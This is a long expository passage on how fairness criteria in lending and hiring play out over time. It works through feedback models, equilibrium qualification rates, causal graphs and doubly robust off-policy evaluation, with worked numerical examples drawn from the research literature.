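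Egalitarian fairness benefits the lender only under further conditions, because it can also raise the advantaged group's cut-off. The lender then turns away people in that group who would have become better customers. The lender's gain from the disadvantaged group has to outweigh this loss, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other, which would open a gap in the opposite direction.

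This definition of dominance counts only the second year's results. This hardly matters for very small weights, because the extra loans cost little in the first year. But a lender that counted both years would generally want to lower the threshold less than one that counted only the second.

### Results on the credit scores

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the 2003 credit scores, 12% of them Black and 88% white. A default costs the simulated lender five times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. An applicant's score falls by 150 points after a default and by 50 after a refusal. They applied Rawlsian fairness and varied how much a repaid loan raises the score.

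| Points gained by repaying | Weight below which a fairer policy dominates | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would set the cut-off for Black applicants at about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stays the same in all three cases. The cut-offs are easier to interpret than the weights because the simulation rescales loss and unfairness before weighting them.

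The egalitarian version produced the opposite result. With a 75-point gain from repaying, the lender's loss after deployment was lowest when it ignored fairness. As the weight on fairness approached 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants are such a large majority that the profit lost on them outweighed the gains on Black applicants.

Even in the Rawlsian case, a policy that "dominates" can still harm borrowers, because unfairness here is measured by refusal rates and not by changes in credit scores. Someone who defaults and is then too risky for a second loan counts the same next year as someone refused both times, although the default lowered their score by 100 points more than the first refusal would have. With a 37.5-point gain from repaying, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Extra loans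 would therefore raise expected scores only in a narrow band below the 83% break-even point, and lowering the cut-off by 35 points could easily go past it.

### When the lender gains because borrowers get worse

Valdrighi and colleagues ran an extreme case to isolate how much a lender that judges itself by accuracy can gain from its borrowers' defaults. Repaying a loan or being refused one leaves a score unchanged, while a default still lowers it by 150 points. The lender breaks even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying.

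Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and a default would lower that chance to 20%. If the lender refuses him, his chance stays at 50%, and next year the lender will make the wrong decision about him half the time. If it lends to him, half the time he repays and stays at 50%. The other half he defaults, and next year the lender can refuse him with only a 20% chance of being wrong. Lending therefore lowers next year's expected error rate from 50% to 35%, because a default makes him more likely to default again and so easier to predict.

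In the simulation, small fairness weights were dominated under this accuracy measure while Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. No weight was dominated when the lender counted only profits and losses on its loans. An accuracy gain after deployment is therefore poor evidence that a fairness policy has helped anyone.

A fairness measure can have the same defect. If it counts only refusals of people who would repay, and a refusal lowers scores more than a default does, refusing more people can improve the measure. The people refused become less likely to repay, so fewer of them count as wrongly refused.

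### Can a response remove a conflict between criteria?

On fixed data, if two groups repay at different rates, no imperfect lending rule can give both groups the same true and false positive rates and also ensure that applicants who get the same decision are equally likely to repay, whichever group they are in. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version of this for risk scores, with exceptions only for perfect prediction and equal repayment rates.

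Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and in each group a lender accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. About 86% of the accepted borrowers in A repay, compared with 63% in B. If B's repayment rate rose to 60%, the same rule would satisfy both requirements.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) looks for policies that bring about this second exception. Its main example is an employer whose hiring rule affects how much workers invest in their skills. One group starts with lower skills or has to pay more to improve them.

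An employer with only one test score and a cut-off for each group can't close the productivity gap while keeping error rates equal. Equal error rates force it to use the same cut-off for both groups, but the disadvantaged group needs a stronger incentive to catch up. An employer that assesses many skills can close the gap by setting different weights for each group on the skills that workers can improve, and use the skills they can't improve to adjust the error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable policies exist when only one of the two disadvantages is present, under simplifying assumptions about skills and how hard they are to improve. In a simulation with both disadvantages, their method came close to satisfying the criteria on new workers.

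The employer has to know how workers will respond before it chooses the policy, which is demanding. The analysis also covers only the eventual population, so it leaves out what happens to workers before then.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, avoid the conflict by changing the consequences of a decision. They first equalize error rates, partly by randomizing, and then adjust rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. For instance, a lender might offer approved borrowers in one group a lower interest rate. This can mean treating people differently even when they receive the same decision, but Penn and Patty argue that plans to steer a population already rely on some unequal treatment.

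### Fair in training, unfair in use

A response can also cause a fairness criterion that was previously met to fail. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) give an invented example in which a model uses income to predict whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. Lenders initially approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, so about 45% become homeowners. The model predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners, which is correct 55% of the time in each group.

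Now suppose lenders use the model to find applicants in the disadvantaged group who need help, and approve 90% of that group's low-income applicants. About 76% of these low-income applicants become homeowners, so the model's negative predictions are right only 24% of the time in that group. They are still right 55% of the time in the other group, so the model no longer satisfies equality of predictive values.

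But the applicants are better off. The model fails the criterion because lenders acted on its predictions and the loans worked, so a failed fairness check after deployment doesn't by itself show that a policy did harm. Demographic parity still holds in this setting, since it doesn't involve outcomes and the applicants are the same as before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* cites later work by Jin and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion and proposes an algorithm to preserve fairness from one deployment to the next.

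Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging predictions against what would happen under a fixed course of action, such as giving no loan. Those outcomes don't depend on how lenders use the model, but nobody observes them for people who got loans, so an analyst has to estimate them. The employer in Somerstep and colleagues' model avoids the problem differently. It works out in advance how the population will respond and imposes the fairness criteria on the resulting population. The homeownership model learned only from outcomes under the old decisions.

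### What the hopeful results assume

The lending result depends heavily on the assumption that refused applicants don't improve on their own. Suppose the applicant at 0.79 would reach 0.9 by next year without a loan, perhaps by paying her other bills on time. The bank would then earn 0.5 by waiting, which is more than the 0.4 it expects next year from lending to her now. The result also assumes that she returns to the same bank. If she takes her improved score to a competitor, the competitor profits from an improvement that the first bank paid for.

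The gain may not all be due to fairness. In the simulation, lending to people just below the break-even point improves the lender's later results in both groups, so a profit-maximizing lender that planned two years ahead would lower both cut-offs even if it gave fairness no weight. The result shows that ignoring fairness can be costly for a short-sighted lender, which is a weaker claim than that fairness costs the lender nothing.

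A lender may have more reason to lend at a loss when it plans over a longer horizon. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) require the gap between two groups' mean scores to stay below a set limit. In a single round, a lender can lose almost all its utility by meeting this limit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, the lender can lend to people whose scores a loan would raise on average, including those who lose it money at first. Their scores drift towards the maximum, and the later profits outweigh the early losses.

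When scores change after every loan, the proof works only if these borrowers very rarely default. The borrowers in the worked example, who repay 70% of the time, default too often. The limit must also allow for any gap due to people whom loans would not help. Still, in a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a policy of maximizing immediate profit, even though the repayment probabilities broke one of the proof's assumptions.

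In other simulations, the short-sighted lender does better. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), the policy that maximized immediate profit accumulated the most utility over 200 steps under every set of dynamics tested, while policies trained to satisfy equal opportunity in the short term lost money overall.

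## What happens when the same rule is applied round after round?

Liu and colleagues follow a lender through one round of loans, and Valdrighi and colleagues through two. If the lender keeps making loans, each round's applicants are affected by the decisions in every earlier round. The rule and the population may both eventually stop changing, and the groups may or may not be equal at that point. Economists studied this problem in hiring long before computer scientists studied it in lending.

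### Stereotypes that come true

An employer can't see directly whether an applicant has the skills for a job. According to the theory of statistical discrimination, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, the employer combines an imperfect signal, such as a test result, with its beliefs about the applicant's group. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, describe how these beliefs can become self-fulfilling. Employers who expect fewer skilled workers in one group hold its members to a stricter standard. Training then leads to a job less often for those workers, so fewer of them train, which confirms the employers' expectation. This can happen even if training costs the same for both groups.

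In 1993 Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury used a model of this kind to show that affirmative action would sometimes, but not always, remove the stereotype. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose workers take a test with three possible results.

| Result | Skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 0 |
| Unclear | 60% | 20% |
| Fail | 0 | 80% |

A bad hire costs the employer four times what a good hire earns it, so the employer hires anyone with at least an 80% chance of being skilled. The job pays $10,000 more than the alternative. Training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 in both groups.

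Either of two beliefs about a group becomes accurate once the employer acts on it. If the employer believes that 80% of the group is skilled, an applicant with an unclear result has a 92% chance of being skilled, and the employer hires the applicant. Training then raises a worker's chance of a job from 20% to 100%, which is worth $8,000, so 80% of workers train. If the employer believes that only 40% of the group is skilled, an applicant with an unclear result has a 67% chance of being skilled, and the employer rejects the applicant. Training then raises the chance of a job from zero to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so 40% of workers train.

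Suppose training rates have settled at 80% in a majority group and 40% in a minority, and a quota requires the employer to hire the same share of each. Without the quota, it hires 84% of the majority and 16% of the minority. If the minority makes up 30% of workers, the most profitable way to comply is to hire 52% of each group, which gives jobs to the minority workers with unclear results. Training becomes worth $8,000 to the minority, and 80% of its next cohort trains. The majority's training rate dips to about 55% because the employer turns away some majority workers with unclear results, but after a few swings both groups settle at 80%. The employer would then hire equal shares even without a quota.

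If the minority makes up only 10% of workers, the employer keeps its profitable majority hires and raises the minority's hiring rate to 84%, which means hiring many people who failed the test. An untrained minority worker now has a 73% chance of a job, so training adds only 27 percentage points, and the share of the minority that trains falls to 27% and eventually to 20%. The employer meets the quota every year, but its low opinion of the minority is more accurate than before. Coate and Loury call this kind of outcome a "patronizing equilibrium", a term *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) also uses.

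### A temporary rule at the entry level

Hu and Chen propose a parity rule that applies only when workers enter the labor market. In their model, workers start in an entry-level market, where firms must hire the same share of each group into the skilled track. Workers later move to a permanent market, where firms hire based on each worker's own record of good and bad results. Both groups have the same spread of ability, but training costs more in the group with the worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who do well in skilled jobs.

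Firms still take the best-trained applicants within each group, so nobody enters without training, and a worker who enters but performs badly doesn't keep the skilled wage. This avoids the problem with the quota above, which gave jobs to people who had failed the test. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well, training gets cheaper for the next generation, more of them train, and the group's reputation rises again. Hu and Chen prove that the two groups' reputations converge. Firms would then hire an equal share of each group even without the rule.

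They also compare this result with the unequal outcomes that arise when firms ignore group membership or discriminate statistically. If firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the parity rule leaves nobody worse off in the long run and some members of the disadvantaged group better off. The proof requires the wage to stay at its maximum, so it doesn't apply once a larger supply of skilled workers pushes the wage down.

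The model also assumes that firms fill a fixed share of places, so they can't respond to the rule by changing how many people they hire. In the model, anyone refused at the entry stage can never compete for skilled work, which makes that stage the obvious place to intervene. A rule there might matter less in a labor market where people get second chances.

### The equilibrium qualification rate

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, leave out the reasons people have for training or saving. They ask only how likely someone is to be qualified next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether the lender accepts them. This takes four probabilities for each group. For example:

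| | Unqualified now | Qualified now |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rejected | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Write α for the group's qualification rate, g₁ for the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and g₀ for the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. The rate in the next round is

α′ = g₁α + g₀(1 − α).

It stops changing when the number of people becoming qualified equals the number ceasing to be, which happens at

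α = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀).

Suppose the lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Then g₁ = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and g₀ = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. The equilibrium rate is 0.14/0.28, or 50%. If the lender loosens its rule and accepts 90% of qualified applicants and 40% of unqualified ones, g₁ rises to 0.88 and g₀ to 0.18, and the equilibrium rate becomes 0.18/0.30, or 60%. The group's rate moves 30% of the remaining distance to 60% each round, from 50% to 53%, then 55.1%, then 56.6%.

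If the two rows are swapped, rejection motivates people and acceptance makes them complacent. The stricter rule still gives an equilibrium rate of 50%. Under the looser rule, g₁ = 0.72 and g₀ = 0.22, so the equilibrium rate falls to 0.22/0.50, or 44%. Zhang and colleagues call the helpful effect of acceptance a "leg-up" and the harmful one a "lack of motivation". Both effects may occur in the same population, and the four probabilities reflect only their net effect.

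A real lender wouldn't keep its rule fixed while the population changed. In the full model, the lender recalculates its most profitable cut-offs every round. When a larger share of a group is qualified, applicants with any given score are more likely to repay, so the lender lowers the group's cut-off. If acceptance helps people become or remain qualified, the lower cut-off increases that share further. If acceptance reduces motivation, the lower cut-off pushes the share back down, and can push it too far.

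Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists as long as the cut-offs respond smoothly to the qualification rates. There may be several, and a population may never reach any of them. The researchers also show that there is only one if, among other conditions, acceptance and rejection have similar enough effects. In simulations based on COMPAS, an American dataset about reoffending, the decision was whether to jail someone. When jail made later reoffending less likely, the reoffending rate oscillated without settling in 29% of 125 combinations of probabilities, but it always settled when jail made reoffending more likely.

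### When a fairness rule narrows the gap

We can compare groups by adding an advantaged group whose unqualified members become qualified more easily. Their chance of becoming qualified is 0.5 after the more helpful decision and 0.3 after the other, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 in the disadvantaged group. Qualified people are alike in both groups. The distribution of scores among qualified people is also the same in both groups, as is the distribution among unqualified people.

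Suppose that without a constraint the lender accepts 90% of qualified and 40% of unqualified applicants in the advantaged group, and 80% and 20% in the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity makes it use the same cut-off for both groups, which accepts, say, 85% of qualified and 30% of unqualified applicants. If these rules stay fixed, the qualification rates settle as follows.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
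|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance helps** | | |
| Advantaged group | 76% | 73% |
| Disadvantaged group | 50% | 55% |
| Gap (points) | 26 | 18 |
| **Rejection helps** | | |
| Advantaged group | 60% | 62% |
| Disadvantaged group | 50% | 47% |
| Gap (points) | 10 | 15 |

The constraint loosens one group's cut-off and tightens the other's, so it moves the two rates in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for both demographic parity and equal opportunity when the groups differ only in these transition probabilities and there is a single equilibrium. If acceptance helps, both criteria narrow the gap or at least don't widen it. If rejection helps, they widen the gap or at least don't narrow it. The disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other in either case.

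The groups may instead respond to decisions in the same way but have different scores. In one case that Zhang and colleagues analyze, qualified people score alike in both groups, but unqualified people tend to score lower in the disadvantaged group. If acceptance helps and the lender earns enough on a good loan relative to its loss on a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap between the groups, while demographic parity either narrows or reverses it.

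A constraint can also create a gap in qualification rates. Zhang and colleagues show that two groups with different score distributions can still reach the same qualification rate under an unconstrained lender, because differences in how they respond to decisions offset the differences in scores. Imposing either criterion then makes the rates unequal. Such an exact balance must be rare, so the result is mainly a warning against using equality in decisions as a stand-in for equality in qualifications.

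Zhang and colleagues also ran the model on the 2003 credit scores, assuming that loans help borrowers qualify. When Black and white borrowers responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity widened the gap in some runs, where qualified people who were refused loans seldom stayed qualified, so its guarantee doesn't hold for every realistic distribution of scores. Although the scores were real, Zhang and colleagues based the borrowers' responses on studies of group lending, where training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. Ordinary credit cards don't provide that training or leadership, so their borrowers may respond differently.

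Changing the cut-offs can move a group's equilibrium rate only within limits set by the probabilities. With the probabilities in the first table of this example, the disadvantaged group's rate would settle at 25% if the lender rejected everyone and 75% if it accepted everyone, and no cut-off can take it outside that range. If another group's highest possible rate were 20%, no pair of cut-offs could make the two groups' rates equal. Someone would have to change the probabilities, for instance by helping rejected applicants repair their finances. Raising any of the four probabilities raises the group's equilibrium rate.

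### Equality at a higher or lower level

Two groups can become equal because one improves or because the other gets worse. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study which of these outcomes demographic parity produces. In their model, an institution knows exactly who is qualified and, without a constraint, accepts only those people. Both groups respond to acceptance rates in the same way, but the model may have several equilibria, so where a group ends up can depend on where it starts.

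Suppose that, without a constraint, a group's qualification rate drifts to 60% if it starts above 40%, and to 20% if it starts below. If one group starts at 60% and the other at 30%, the first stays at 60% and the second falls to 20%. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, which the institution can achieve in two ways at the starting rates. It can accept only half of the qualified people in the stronger group and all of those in the weaker group, which makes both acceptance rates 30%. Or it can accept all the qualified people in both groups plus 43% of the unqualified people in the weaker group, which makes both rates 60%.

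Mouzannar and colleagues call these under-acceptance and over-acceptance. The choice depends on the sizes of the groups and on the gain from a good decision and the loss from a bad one. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan chooses under-acceptance if the stronger group makes up less than 80% of applicants, and over-acceptance if it makes up more. The same incentive led Liu and colleagues' lender to over-lend to a small group.

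Under-acceptance doesn't change how the institution treats the weaker group, so that group still drifts to 20%, and the stronger group falls to the same level. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the groups almost always become equal this way, provided that people who are already qualified are at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as people who aren't. The constraint never raises the institution's long-run profit and may lower it.

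Over-acceptance doesn't change how the institution treats the stronger group, which stays at 60%. If the weaker group catches up, it also reaches 60%, and the institution is at least as well off in the long run as it would have been otherwise. But the weaker group may not catch up, and in the hiring example's patronizing equilibrium, which is a case of over-acceptance, it never does.

Mouzannar and colleagues connect this to the "mismatch hypothesis", the disputed claim that admitting less-qualified students under affirmative action reduces the number who eventually succeed. In their model, either critics or supporters of over-acceptance can be right, depending on whether the groups equalize. The model doesn't settle the dispute for any actual law school, because nobody has measured the response functions that the answer depends on.

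A population may also take a long time to reach an equilibrium. To illustrate how gradually populations change, Mouzannar and colleagues cite the share of Americans aged 25 and over who have a bachelor's degree. In 1967 it was 13% of men and 8% of women. Women did not catch up until 2015, when it was 33% of women and 32% of men. Over such a period, an admissions office would probably have changed its rules several times.

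### Groups that differ only in where they start

Raab and Liu show that a lender who ignores group membership to avoid these difficulties can preserve an old inequality indefinitely, even between groups that differ only in their starting point.

In one example, a bank serves several isolated communities and uses the same cut-off score for all of them. The distribution of scores among qualified people is the same in every community, as is the distribution among unqualified people. People decide whether to become qualified by copying neighbours who seem to be doing well. Someone whose friend built up a credit history, got a loan and now runs a successful business may build up a credit history too. Someone whose neighbours prospered after getting loans without being qualified may decide not to bother.

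Raab and Liu describe this imitation with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If s is a community's qualification rate, and W₁ and W₀ measure how well qualified and unqualified people do on average, the next rate is

s′ = sW₁ / (sW₁ + (1 − s)W₀).

The effect is easier to see in odds, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people. Dividing s′ by 1 − s′ shows that each community's odds are multiplied by W₁/W₀ every round. The bank uses one cut-off, so this factor is the same for every community. If 60% of one community and 30% of another are qualified at the start, their odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If being qualified works 20% better, so that W₁/W₀ is 1.2, the rates rise to 64% and 34% after one round, and the ratio of the odds is still 3.5.

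Qualification rates stop changing when being qualified and being unqualified work equally well. The bank's cut-off depends only on the overall rate, so if two equally large communities reach equilibrium at an overall rate of 45%, their own rates could be 60% and 30% or 45% each. The bank meets equal opportunity throughout, and it also rejects unqualified people at the same rate in each community. A small, temporary loosening of the cut-off for everyone doesn't remove the gap, because the communities return to it when the loosening ends.

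Raab and Liu simulated three alternatives with two groups of equal size. Demographic parity led to a patronizing equilibrium. Separate profit-maximizing cut-offs made the groups equal, because each group moved independently to the same qualification rate. Feedback control, as they call it, also made the groups equal. Under this method, the bank keeps nearly the same cut-off for everyone but shifts it slightly for each group according to the current gap in qualification rates. This violates equal opportunity slightly until the gap closes.

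The failure of demographic parity here depends heavily on the payoffs in the simulation. An unqualified borrower had a success score of 5.5, compared with 1 for a qualified borrower, so generous lending encouraged people to copy the unqualified borrowers. The success of separate cut-offs is just as sensitive to the setting. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), where loans change people's probability of repaying, lenders that maximize returns separately in each group can produce a "Matthew effect", in which early advantages accumulate.

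Raab and Liu acknowledge that complete isolation is the least realistic part of their model. They conjecture that even fairly weak contact between communities would eventually make them equal. They also warn that the groups who fail to learn from each other may not be divided by race or sex. The permanent gap is therefore best taken as a limiting case, though a group-blind rule might still leave a gap for a very long time in a population with a little mixing.

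### Simulated lenders, inspectors and colleges

Proofs like these need simple populations. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated lending, attention allocation and college admissions over many rounds, and concluded that one-round analyses miss some long-run effects.

The lending simulation runs a version of Liu and colleagues' model for 100 steps. It compares a bank that maximizes immediate profit with one that does so subject to equal opportunity. Srinivasan reports that the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent too much to it, so the credit gap ended up wider than under profit maximization. But the disadvantaged group also received far more loans in total, so it was arguably better off in its access to loans, despite being worse off in credit scores.

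In the attention simulation, an agency has too few inspectors to watch every site closely. Incidents become less frequent at a site that gets attention and more frequent at one that doesn't, whereas the crime rates in Ensign and colleagues' urn model never changed. A greedy agency estimates the current incident rates and sends each inspector wherever an incident seems most likely, without considering how its visits will change those rates. In later experiments on a basic version of this environment, *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) found that every policy trained on long-run results did better than the greedy one, including those trained with a fairness constraint.

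*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the admissions simulation, in which colleges choose among students who can change their recorded features at different costs, for instance by taking preparation courses. These courses may change only a student's score, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model covers changes in real qualifications. A college that raises its cut-off in response to higher scores may then be selecting for the ability to pay.

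### When acceptance helps some people and harms others

Zhang and colleagues' clearest results cover populations in which acceptance helps everyone or harms everyone. Ordinary lending probably fits neither description, because a loan helps borrowers who repay and harms those who default.

In the two-state example, suppose a qualified person stays qualified with probability 0.9 if accepted and 0.7 if rejected, while an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.1 if accepted and 0.3 if rejected.

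| Qualified people accepted | Unqualified people accepted | Equilibrium qualification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 65% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 95% | 70% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The rate rises and then falls as the lender accepts more people, much like Liu and colleagues' outcome curve for a single round. Loosening the rule from 80% and 20% to 90% and 40% now makes almost no difference. The same change raised the rate by 10 points when acceptance helped everyone and lowered it by 6 when acceptance harmed everyone. Whether a fairness criterion helps the group depends on which side of the peak the group starts from and how far the criterion moves it. Zhang and colleagues found that in mixed cases like this one, slight changes in the scores or the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

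Better prediction raises the rate more than a looser cut-off does here. A lender that accepted every qualified applicant and no unqualified ones would bring the rate to 75%, higher than any rule in the table. When acceptance helps everyone, that lender would bring the rate to only 50%, while one that accepted everybody would bring it to 75%.

To know which case it is in, a lender has to estimate all four probabilities for each group. Its own repayment records don't cover two of them, which describe what happens to people after it rejects them.

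## What does a causal model of the decision process add?

A lender applying Liu and colleagues' model, or Zhang and colleagues', has to estimate the model's probabilities from past records. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, use causal models to improve these estimates. They also show that many seemingly different models of fairness over time can be written in the same causal form.

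### Lending as a set of equations

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, showing how its causes and random noise determine its value. For the lending model, let G be an applicant's group, X the credit score, T the lender's decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and Y whether the applicant would repay a loan (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each U is a noise term that represents everything the model leaves out.

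G = f_G(U_G)

X = f_X(G, U_X)

T = f_T(X, G, U_T)

Y = f_Y(X, G, U_Y)

The next score is X + 75 if the applicant gets a loan and repays it, X − 150 if they default, and X if the lender refuses them. Y describes what applicants would do if they had a loan, so it has a value even for people the lender refuses. Statisticians call such a variable a potential outcome.

Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. The graph can't contain a cycle, but it can still represent feedback because this year's score and next year's score are separate variables.

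Writing out the equations also reveals a discrepancy between Liu and colleagues' analysis of lending and their code. The analysis makes repayment depend only on the score, whereas the code gives each group its own repayment rate at each score. Creager and colleagues follow the code, so their graph has an arrow from group (G) to repayment (Y).

### Observing a decision, forcing it, and replacing the rule

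In the worked example, 20% of group A repay with probability 0.9, 20% with probability 0.7 and 60% with probability 0.5. The profit-maximizing bank lends only to the best band, so its files show that 90% of its borrowers in group A repay. This figure, the average of Y given T = 1, is high because the bank chose borrowers who were likely to repay.

An analyst can work out what would happen if everyone got a loan by replacing the equation for T with T = 1 and leaving the other equations unchanged. Creager and colleagues call this an atomic intervention and write it do(T = 1). In this simulated experiment, where the bank lends to everybody, the repayment rate drops to 62%.

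Banks are unlikely to try that, so a policy intervention, do(f_T → π), is more useful. It replaces the equation for T with a new rule π that can still depend on the applicant's score and group. For example, π could lend to the top 40% of group A.

| | Share of A with loans | Borrowers who repay | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the current rule | 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| Force a loan on everyone | 100% | 62% | −10.5 |
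| Replace the rule with π | 40% | 80% | +12 |

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses the terms "hard" and "soft" intervention for the same distinction. In these terms, each fairness criterion in Liu and colleagues' model selects one π, a pair of cut-offs, and they compare the expected profit and score changes under each.

### From one loan to many rounds

Creager and colleagues also write down a general model of repeated decisions. With k for the round, it is

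Tᵏ = f_T(Xᵏ, G, noise)

Xᵏ⁺¹ = f_X(Xᵏ, Tᵏ, G, noise).

This is close to a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It differs in that group membership persists and can affect every step. Within any one group, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process.

Even this bare model can produce a feedback loop. Suppose the cut-off is 620, a loan raises a score by 10 points on average and a refusal lowers it by 10. If one group starts at 630 and the other at 610, and everyone in a group has the same score, their scores after five rounds are 680 and 560. The gap grows from 20 points to 120, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

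The paper redraws several other models in this way, including Hu and Chen's labor market and a simulation of news recommendations. The graphs make some differences between models easy to see. For example, a decision in Liu and colleagues' model changes the future of the person who receives it, while in Mouzannar and colleagues' model it changes the group's qualification rate but not that person's future. Redrawing a model proves nothing new about it, but it lets an analyst replace one equation and rerun the rest.

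### Estimating a new rule from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old decision rule to estimate what a new one would do. Lenders need it when trying the new rule on real applicants would be unsafe or unethical. Their main difficulty is selective labels, meaning that they see the profit or loss only on loans they made.

The simplest method is regression. The lender fits a model that predicts profit from score and group among its past borrowers, then applies it to everyone the new rule would accept. If the new cut-off is lower than the old one, the model must predict profit at scores where the lender has made few loans or none. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, also note that the analyst fits this model without regard to the new rule, so it may be most accurate for applicants who hardly affect the estimate of that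 rule's profit.

Another method, reweighting, relies on some randomness in the old decisions. If the old rule lent to 10% of applicants from a given group with a given score, each of those borrowers can represent ten similar applicants. This requires no model of repayment, but the lending probabilities must be correct, and a few borrowers can dominate the result.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two. For n applicants, it estimates the average profit under the new rule as

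(1/n) Σ [ Cᵢuᵢ/Pᵢ − (Cᵢ − Pᵢ)fᵢ/Pᵢ ].

Cᵢ is 1 if the new rule would repeat the old decision on applicant i, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢ is the probability of such a match, given the applicant's score and group. uᵢ is the actual profit, and fᵢ is the profit the regression predicts under the new decision. Both are zero for a refusal.

The first term is the reweighting estimate, and the second uses the regression. If the decisions differ, Cᵢ is 0 and the bracket reduces to fᵢ, the prediction. If they match, the bracket equals fᵢ + (uᵢ − fᵢ)/Pᵢ. Dividing the prediction's error, uᵢ − fᵢ, by Pᵢ makes it also count for similar applicants whose decisions didn't match.

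In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants from group A's middle band, each repays with probability 0.7, and lending to each loses the bank 0.5 on average. Under the old rule, the bank lent to ten of them at random and seven repaid, so it lost 5 in total. The new rule would accept all 100. The regression, fitted mostly to better applicants, predicts a profit of 0.2 per loan, or 20 in total. But the ten actual loans fell short of their predicted total of 2 by 7, and scaling that error up tenfold to cover all 100 applicants gives 70. The corrected estimate is 20 − 70 = −50, or −0.5 per applicant, which matches the true average.

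The lender might also get the probability wrong, and think that the old rule lent to 20% of these applicants.

| What the lender gets wrong | Regression | Reweighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The prediction | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The probability | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Both | +0.2 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it remains unbiased when only the prediction or only the probability is wrong. Dudík and colleagues prove that its bias is the average product of the two errors. Here the prediction is 0.7 too high and the relative error in the probability is 0.5, so the bias is 0.35. When both are wrong, the combined estimate can be worse than reweighting alone, as the last row shows. Chance variation in the sample can also make the estimate inaccurate. If six of the ten borrowers had repaid instead of seven, the estimate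 with only the prediction wrong would have been −1.

All of this requires that nothing except score and group affects both the lender's decision and repayment. Creager and colleagues derive this condition, known as the backdoor criterion, from their graph. It fails if loan officers act on unrecorded impressions that predict repayment, as they may have at D'Amour's microlender. The lender's records can't show whether the condition holds, because they could be the same whether or not officers acted on such impressions.

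Creager and colleagues accept that assumptions like this are hard to test, but argue that a graph at least makes them visible, so that regulators and other people without technical training can question them. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but it doesn't show that any particular arrow was rightly left out. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) is more pessimistic and argues that models with independent noise terms often can't capture the right counterfactuals. However, it mainly criticizes methods that compare a person with an imagined version of the same person, which is harder than estimating a group's average under a new cut-off.

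### An equal-opportunity rule, judged from a profit-maximizer's files

To compare the estimators, Creager and colleagues simulated 13 datasets of 10,000 applicants each from Liu and colleagues' model. They used 11 for fitting, one for choosing a new rule and one for testing it. The old lender maximized profit with a cut-off of 620 for both groups. As in the worked example, a default cost it four times what a repaid loan earned. Creager and colleagues then reversed each of the lender's decisions with probability 10%, so that some applicants below 620 got loans.

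The doubly robust estimates of profit had smaller errors than the regression estimates in both groups across the range of new cut-offs. Regression did worst at low cut-offs, where the old lender had made few loans. The results for score changes were similar.

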